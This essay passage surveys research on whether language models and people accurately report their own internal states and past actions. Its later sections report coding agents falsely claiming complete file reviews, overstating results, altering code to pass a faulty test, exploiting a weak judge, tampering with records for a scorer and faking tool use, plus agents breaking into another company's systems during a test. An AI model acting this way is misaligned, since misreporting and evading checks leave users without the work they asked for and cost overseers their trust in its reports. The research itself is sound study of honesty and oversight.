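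Researchers disagree about whether that counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues, who ran this test, require a model to represent its own states as states. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some measure of activity passed a threshold, and could be very reliable without representing any state as a state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* counts detecting an internal change as introspection if the report depends on the change by an internal route and doesn't simply put it into words. For someone relying on the report, the models' mistakes matter more than this dispute. A threshold rule would be useful if it responded only to tampering, but these models also reported tampering when someone had just written an odd prompt.

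Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test that used no injections. In that test, Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some examples, and asked it to sort more. The model did well, apparently by consulting its activations. But the groups also reflected the sentences' content, such as whether they described a wrong action. For some groupings, a classifier given only the input did at least as well as the model. For others, Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels used to define the groups, so that the groups no longer followed the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would have got by always choosing the larger group.

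### Information that doesn't reach the report

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used a task in which a general tendency to say yes doesn't help. The researchers disturb a model's activations for one of nine sentences as it reads them, and the model then has to identify that sentence. Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to find the disturbed sentence from the model's activations just before it answered.

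They tested OLMo 3 32B at several stages of training. After 8.4 billion tokens of text, the classifier correctly located the disturbance from the model's activations 98.3 per cent of the time, but the model's own answers were at chance. In the released base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, the classifier was right 99.1 per cent of the time and the model 89.6 per cent.

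The early failure may have little to do with self-knowledge, since a model at that stage may not be able to follow the question. The classifier also had 288 labelled trials to learn from, while the model had no examples. The later success also calls for caution. When the researchers disturbed layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy was only 37.7 per cent. Even in an untrained network, the classifier found the disturbed sentence 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent when the researchers shuffled its training labels. Rubin and colleagues argue that the disturbance leaves a trace so obvious that a model could report it without any general ability to inspect its internal computation.

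The comparison also exposes a difficulty with the stricter definition of introspection. An observer who had only the text could only guess, because the text was the same wherever the disturbance fell. The released model has privileged access compared with that observer. But an observer with the classifier would beat the model by almost ten percentage points, with one small extra calculation. Whether the model has privileged access therefore depends on whether the observer may look inside it and whether the labelled examples count as special knowledge.

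A model may fail to report a state even when it can learn to name it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and could still be detected where the model formed its answer. After training, the model could name the state without error. Without this training, the researchers' questions produced no more reports of the state than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. A model's failure to report a state is therefore poor evidence that the state is absent.

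### How a disturbance becomes a report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. By default, one group of components, which the researchers call gates, promotes the answer "No". An injected concept activates components in earlier layers that suppress these gates. The early components vary by concept, but they act on the same gates. Naming the concept depends on mostly separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models can detect an injection without identifying the concept.

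The model's detection of injected concepts involves more than a push towards "yes". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected easily and injected the difference between them, in one direction and then in reverse. The model detected both injections in 23.3 per cent of pairs. If an injection worked only by pushing the activations in one direction that favours "yes", reversing it should push them towards "no".

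The ability to detect injections seems to come from later training. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. OLMo got better at detection after learning from pairs of better and worse answers, but not after imitating example answers. The researchers suspected that training models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts, so they removed the activation pattern that leads Gemma to refuse.

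| | Ordinary Gemma | Refusal pattern removed |
|---|---|---|
| Injections detected | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| False alarms | 0% | 7.3% |
| Concept detected and named | 4.6% | 24.1% |

Removing the pattern may have changed only how readily Gemma said yes. The figures in the right-hand column correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. A model with the same sensitivity, but a criterion so strict that it reported only 10.8 per cent of injections, would give a false alarm about once in 850 trials, so an observed rate of zero is unsurprising. Like Pereira's participants, the ordinary model may have had information that it seldom reported. The researchers also trained a single small addition to the model's activations, which raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts not used in that training, without increasing false alarms.

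*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found a similar division in three smaller models that were asked which of ten words the researchers had disturbed. One group of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, affected whether the model reported a disturbance. One or two other heads helped select the position. When the researchers redirected these heads to the wrong word, that word became the most common answer. The reports were therefore based on an internal signal, and interfering with that signal could make them false.

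### Predicting one's own answers

Nobody injects concepts into a model in normal use, so a model's success at detecting injected concepts may reveal little about ordinary processing. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested unaltered models in *Me, Myself, and π*. In one task, a model had to predict a particular word of its answer, such as the fourth, without writing the answer first. In another, it had to predict what it would choose in an ethical dilemma if it reasoned before choosing. On average across the tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021).

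The other models had little information about the model they were predicting, however, because they hadn't learned from its answers. In an earlier and fairer comparison by Binder and colleagues, a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which describes this result, calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed. For example, according to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models' apparent advantage in reporting on themselves in a study of judgements about language came largely from similarity between models.

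On ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would choose after reasoning were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues take this as definitive evidence that models have access to their later decisions. But they also found that asking a smaller model for a prediction spread its attention more evenly over the dilemma, which they suggest leads to a more careful analysis. If so, asking for a prediction may have improved GPT-5.2's judgement about the dilemma without giving it any knowledge of itself.

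### Training models to report their activations

If models seldom report their internal states, researchers might train them to do so. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained hundreds of models to report simple internal quantities, such as how active one artificial neuron was at a given word. After ordinary training on correct answers, the models' reports closely followed the neuron's activity on new text. But when the researchers replaced that activity with a random value, the reports for many neurons, particularly those in late layers, did not reflect the change.

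The models had learned to infer the neuron's usual activity from signals that normally accompany it. Like the typist's habitual "I typed 'their'", these reports were usually right but not grounded.

| Accuracy on natural activity | Accuracy on substituted activity | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The report relies on other signals |
| Low | High | The model detects anomalies but can't read the normal state |
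| High | High | The report depends on the activity it describes |

They then substituted random values during training as well, and taught the models to report the substituted value. The training minimised:

total error = w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on substituted values) + β × (change in the model's ordinary predictions)

The weight w balances the two kinds of report, while β discourages changes to how the model handles text in general. After training, reports followed the substituted values much better and were more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali for a model trained on English. The skill carried over to new positions in the text but not to neurons or layers that the model hadn't trained on, so the models learned to read particular signals but did not become generally introspective.

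In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report states that occur in normal use. Some models divide their work among many subnetworks called experts, and Geiping asked these models which expert a given layer had ranked highest for a particular word. In a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess is right once in 256 tries. He reports that models can learn to answer such questions without losing other abilities. He calls this proprioception because researchers can check the answers against the actual state, as a person can check where an arm is by looking.

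Geiping's definition requires the report to change when the state changes naturally, even if the visible text stays the same, but it allows any internal route from the state to the report. A model could therefore meet the definition by inferring which expert was probably active from related signals. Substituting a different expert, as Tang and colleagues substituted neuron values, would show whether the model's reports depend on the selection itself.

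Models also seem to learn to do a task separately from learning to describe how they do it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* reports that, during training, models learned to make good decisions long before they could report on them faithfully, and that faithful reports then appeared abruptly. Something similar may have happened with addition, but training on ordinary text does not correct a model when it describes its own method wrongly.

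### Reports of ordinary reasons

Some models can report some artificial disturbances through an internal route, and training can make reports of particular activations depend on those activations. Neither result shows that a model can explain an ordinary answer, because one neuron's activity isn't a reason, and a model could notice an injected concept without being able to explain how it added two numbers.

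An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, described in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, comes closer. They trained models to make choices by giving randomly generated weights to different features, and the models could report those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, nobody could have guessed them from a general theory of what usually matters in such choices. This avoids the main problem with Nisbett and Bellows's study of job applicants, where observers could often guess what participants would say. But, as Plunkett and colleagues note, the models may have stored facts about themselves during training and recalled them later, without monitoring any particular choice. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes training models to report behaviours they have learned, and it also leaves open whether the result is introspection in the strict sense.

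A more direct test would change the reason for an answer while keeping the text the same, then ask the model for an explanation. For example, researchers could suppress the rule for numbers ending in 6 and 9 and check whether the model still said it had carried the 1. They can already alter plans in this way. Anthropic found that Claude, when writing a rhyming couplet, had planned to end the second line with "rabbit" before starting it. When the researchers suppressed that concept, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. If they also asked Claude for its planned rhyme before it wrote the line, they could check whether its answer changed with the plan.

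## How well do reports of past behaviour match the record?

Phones and computers can log how long people use them, so researchers can check people's reports of their use against the logs. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 106 comparisons between logs and people's own reports of their digital media use. The reports correlated only moderately with the logs and rarely matched them. Questionnaires about problematic use correlated even more weakly with the logs.

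The typists and speakers in earlier experiments reported a single act within seconds, but someone estimating her screen time has to add up hundreds of brief acts that she never counted. Parry and colleagues note that people find it hard to recall frequent, routine acts. They treat a self-report as a measure of what someone believes she does, which can differ from what she does.

A moderate correlation is little help in judging one person's answer. Suppose that phone use averages 4 hours a day with a standard deviation of 1.5 hours, and that reports correlate with logs at .4. Without asking a woman anything, we could be 95 per cent sure that she uses her phone for between 1.1 and 6.9 hours a day. If her report is one standard deviation above the average report, the range becomes 1.9 to 7.3 hours, which is hardly narrower.

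Correlations also don't reflect errors that everyone shares. If everybody reported exactly half of their true use, the correlation would be perfect even though every report was wrong.

### Students and their friends

Other people might know someone's habits better than she does. Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, first asked 61 people how accurately people judge their own everyday behaviour and that of others they know well. The respondents expected people to judge themselves more accurately on all 25 behaviours except laughing.

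The researchers then tested this with 80 students, who rated how much they did various things compared with the average person. Friends, parents and partners rated the students on the same behaviours. For four days, the students wore a recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and assistants coded what they heard. The table shows how closely the ratings correlated with the recordings.

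| Behaviour | Student's own rating | Ratings by friends and family |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | .55 | .39 |
| Arguing | .28 | −.05 |
| Talking one-on-one | −.06 | .25 |
| Attending class | .07 | .33 |
| Average of 20 behaviours | .26 | .26 |

A single friend did almost as well as the group, with an average of .23. By the definition used for actions, the students had no privileged access to their habits overall, even though they were present for everything they did and their friends were not.

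If two students are picked at random and both measures are normally distributed, the student with the higher rating also does the behaviour more with a probability of about ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the ratings and the behaviour. This probability is 58 per cent for the average behaviour and 69 per cent for the students' own ratings of watching television, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

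Some of this inaccuracy comes from the test. Four days of brief recordings are an imperfect sample of what someone usually does, and students may have had different ideas of the average person. These problems affected the friends' ratings too, so the comparison between students and friends is more trustworthy than the size of the correlations. Differences on particular behaviours are less certain, because only three of the 20 were statistically significant and we would expect one by chance. The students also gave their ratings before the recordings began, so they were describing their usual behaviour rather than remembering those four days. Beer and Vazire (2017), in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, used the same kind of recorder with 87 people over two days and again found modest effects.

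Language models do worse when researchers ask about their habits in general terms. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct reports of how they would behave in a described situation had an average correlation of .04 with their measured behaviour. Asking them to choose which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour raised this to .22. The models also understated how often they behaved harmfully, but much less when the question was about a generic subject instead of themselves. The paper concludes that the useful part of their answers was knowledge about AI assistants in general. Nisbett and Bellows's participants seem to have relied on general knowledge in much the same way.

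### What coding agents say they have done

Questions about habits are hard to answer without a tally. An AI agent can more easily report on a task it has just finished, because it acts through tools, such as commands that open files or run tests, and the software logs each use. But in April 2025, researchers at Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model had claimed to take actions it hadn't taken. Later studies measured how often agents make such false claims.

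Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. They counted a file as opened if the agent had received at least one line found only in that file. They also planted defects in the files and checked whether the agent reported them. Another model compared each report with the list of opened files.

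| What the agent did | Runs (of 1,140) | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32%) | 32% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 (13%) | 77% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 (19%) | 42% |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 (36%) | 58% |

When agents missed files, their reports were misleading 80 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for one version of GPT-5.6. More capable models were no more honest about what they had missed. Agents that admitted missing files overlooked the most defects, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

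These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks and made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of ordinary use in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 reports from real conversations between programmers and agents and compared them with the record of the work. In 162 of them (37 per cent), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported. Most individual claims were sound, with about one in five unfaithful, judging by the scores the researchers published for a detector.

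The researchers also examined 339 unfaithful claims that agents had admitted to after users challenged them. In 69 per cent, the agent overstated what its work had achieved. Only 4 per cent misstated whether or when the agent had taken an action, or what that action had changed. In one case, an agent combined two versions of a program, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had uploaded the work to the wrong place so, like Bermúdez's man with no internet connection, it had done the smaller action (uploading the work) but not the larger one (delivering the change the user wanted). The sample includes only claims that a user noticed and disputed, so false claims about actions may be rarer or more common overall than in this sample.

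To sort out these errors, users sent an average of 4.3 further messages, and the agents spent an average of 12.7 minutes responding and running tools, though half the cases took them under six minutes.

### Saying too little

A report can mislead without containing a false statement. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions. GPT-5.6 sometimes changed its program to satisfy the faulty test and reported that "all five tests pass", which was true, but the program no longer did what the user had asked. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 pointed out the contradiction in 238 of 240 attempts. That is a much better record than earlier Claude models had in the file reviews, but one contradictory test is easier to notice and mention than a few unread files. A low rate of misleading reports on one kind of task is therefore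 weak evidence of honesty on another.

Counting false reports also requires judgement. In one of 13 confirmed overclaims in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), the agent began its message by saying that both functions were implemented. It also said in that message that its own tests had failed because a software package was missing, which would have warned a careful reader.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much agents leave out of their reports. They wrote questions about what had happened during 37 coding tasks, such as which attempts had failed and what risks remained. Agents correctly answered 93.6 per cent of the questions about their own work. A model that read only the agents' reports correctly answered 52.0 per cent, while the same model with the full record correctly answered 92.7 per cent.

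In one case, an agent had noticed that a password change could cause a server error for some users, but its progress reports didn't explain when this would happen. Some gap between what an agent notices and what it reports is harmless, because a good report leaves out many details, but the gap was still 36 points on questions that two models judged relevant to a supervisor. In most cases, the reports mentioned the matter but gave too little detail to answer the question.

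So the agents could usually find the information when a user knew what to ask, but a user who has never heard of a failed attempt is unlikely to ask about it.

### When "passed" is usually true

Suppose an agent's tests pass in 80 per cent of its runs. It says "passed" in 98 per cent of the runs where they pass and in 40 per cent of the runs where they fail. Otherwise it says "failed". In 1,000 runs, we would expect:

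| | Agent says "passed" | Agent says "failed" |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 784 | 16 |
| Tests failed | 80 | 120 |

The agent reports "passed" 864 times and is right 784 times, or about 91 per cent. The other 80 were failures, and they make up 40 per cent of all the agent's failures. A user who hears only the first figure may not realise how many failures the agent reports as successes.

Most of the 91 per cent comes from the tests usually passing. An agent that said "passed" every time, like the typist who reports "their" out of habit, would be right in 80 per cent of runs. To separate the agent's contribution, let p be the share of runs that pass, t the chance that it says "passed" after a pass, and f the chance that it says so after a failure:

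P(pass | says "passed") = pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

With t = 0.98 and f = 0.40, a report of "passed" multiplies the odds of success by 0.98 ÷ 0.40, or 2.45. If the agent moves to harder work and only 30 per cent of its runs pass, its claims of success will be right 51 per cent of the time, even if its reporting habits stay the same. Those habits may also get worse. Smyth and colleagues suggest that as work becomes harder or more tedious, doing it takes more effort, while claiming to have done it still takes little.

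An agent's admission of failure may deserve more trust than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents built and improved other agents, the record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, though with so few reports the true error rate for such admissions could still be as high as about 13 per cent. This pattern makes sense if agents gain nothing by pretending to have failed, but it could change if admitting failure began to bring rewards.

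### Training a model to confess

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed o3's false claims on graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful, so it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, but when they missed files in the review tasks, 94 per cent of their reports were still misleading. Nobody tested the same models without the training, so it may still have had an effect.

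OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different method. After a model has answered, it receives a request for a second output, called a confession, in which it must:

1. list the instructions its answer should have followed, including any the user only implied;
2. judge whether the answer followed each one;
3. mention anything it was unsure about.

A separate model scores the confession for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model that wrote the answer isn't penalised for admitting that it cheated. In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although some counts were wrong, and then admitted in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement.

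OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9 per cent if the model broke them in half of cases, and 44 per cent if it broke them in a tenth.

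Another experiment provides better evidence that the separate reward matters. OpenAI trained a model with a judge that was easy to fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI thinks this happens because telling the truth is easier than inventing a story that will satisfy the judge. That may stop being true as models get better at predicting which stories a judge will believe.

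According to OpenAI, when the model failed to confess, it had usually misunderstood an ambiguous instruction or not realised that it had made a mistake. Rewarding honesty can't make a model report an error it hasn't noticed. But the request for a confession may also help it notice more errors, because it has to check its answer against a list of instructions. So some of the improvement may come from better checking rather than greater honesty. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says it used relatively little data and computation.

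The Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns against using confessions to train away the behaviour they reveal, because a model could avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by hiding its misbehaviour. *Split Personality Training* (2026) warns that honesty training could affect how a model does its ordinary work. To avoid this, the researchers put the honest persona in a small set of added weights, which they switch off during that work. The paper also describes earlier work in which models trained to admit simple factual mistakes became more willing to reveal hidden goals.

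Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, when asked about traits such as inventing citations or promoting itself, falsely admitted to them in 17.5 to 20 per cent of answers, compared with at most 2.5 per cent for two Qwen models. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a model that had been given no harmful trait confessed to specific and sinister goals, whose details depended largely on the researchers' questions. Counting only admissions would have made this model seem unusually honest.

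### Four causes of a false report

A false report can have at least four causes, which require different remedies.

| Cause | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the event | An agent repeats a helper program's false claim to have read a file | The information never reached the agent |
| Loss of the record | Someone forgets how often she used her phone last week | She was right at the time but is wrong later, and seeing the record corrects her |
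| Plausible guess | An agent says a repair works because such repairs usually do | It says the same whether or not the repair works |
| Deliberate misstatement | An agent knows the tests failed and says they passed | It states the truth elsewhere, or as soon as the lie stops paying |

The causes can combine. Someone who has forgotten her screen time has no memory to base an answer on, so she will usually guess. Guessing may also explain the success bias in models' claims of authorship.

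In the file reviews, the files were small enough for each model to hold all of them at once, so a shortage of space can't explain why agents left some unopened. Lack of access could explain some false claims, because many agents gave part of the work to helper programs and may have trusted the helpers' reports. Smyth and colleagues therefore ran an extra experiment with six models, in which they required or forbade helpers. When helpers were required, the agents opened more files, but their reports on incomplete reviews became no more honest, and Claude models' reports became less honest. GPT models misled users in nearly all their incomplete reviews even when they worked alone and had the record of every file they had opened.

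The two remaining explanations for a false report are guessing and deliberate misstatement. An agent trained on tasks that it always finished could learn to end with "I reviewed every file" without consulting the record. An agent whose graders preferred confident reports could learn to make that claim even when it had registered that it hadn't reviewed them all. Smyth and colleagues consider both kinds of training plausible, but they deliberately measure false claims without regard to intent.

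Researchers could copy a run just as the agent finishes its report and ask the copy which files it opened. If the copy couldn't say, the agent would either lack the record or be unable to access it. If the copy listed the files correctly, the agent would have had the information but might not have used it in the report. Similarly, people in a choice-blindness study remembered ratings they had just failed to defend.

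Showing that an agent lied requires evidence that it was using the truth when it wrote the false statement. Its written reasoning sometimes provides a clue. Before the model wrote the letter with alternating sentence lengths, it noted that its counts might "not be exact", so it knew the numbers it was about to print were unreliable. OpenAI treats this as an attempt to trick the grader, but the note doesn't show that the model knew any particular count was wrong.

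Researchers can also test whether an agent had the information to report a failure by changing its incentives. If it starts reporting failures when honesty is rewarded, and receives no new information, it must already have had the information. But the reward might also make it check more carefully, so researchers would have to keep it from rereading the log. Anthropic avoided the problem of proving intent by studying models that generate statements they believe to be false. The methods that worked best were prompts that encourage honesty and training on general examples that discourage deception. Neither method would help a model report information it had never received.

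### Rereading the log

An agent can get most of what it knows about its past actions by rereading. Its commands and their results stay in the text it processes, at least until the software removes them. If it rereads that text, finds that three tests failed and says so, its report is accurate and grounded. But its access is indirect, like that of a woman who looks up her screen time before saying how much she uses her phone.

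In the study of what agents leave unsaid, agents were only about one percentage point better at answering questions on their own work than a model that had read the same record. Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares each claim with the log. It caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. To understand completed actions, an outsider with the log seems to need little or nothing from the agent's own point of view.

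A report that matches the log can still be false if the log isn't genuine. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to do well on a security test. Some expected the scorer to inspect their records and tried out ways of tampering with those records. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool use. An agent that reread such a transcript could sincerely report actions that never took place, and an outsider who checked its report against the same transcript would find no error.
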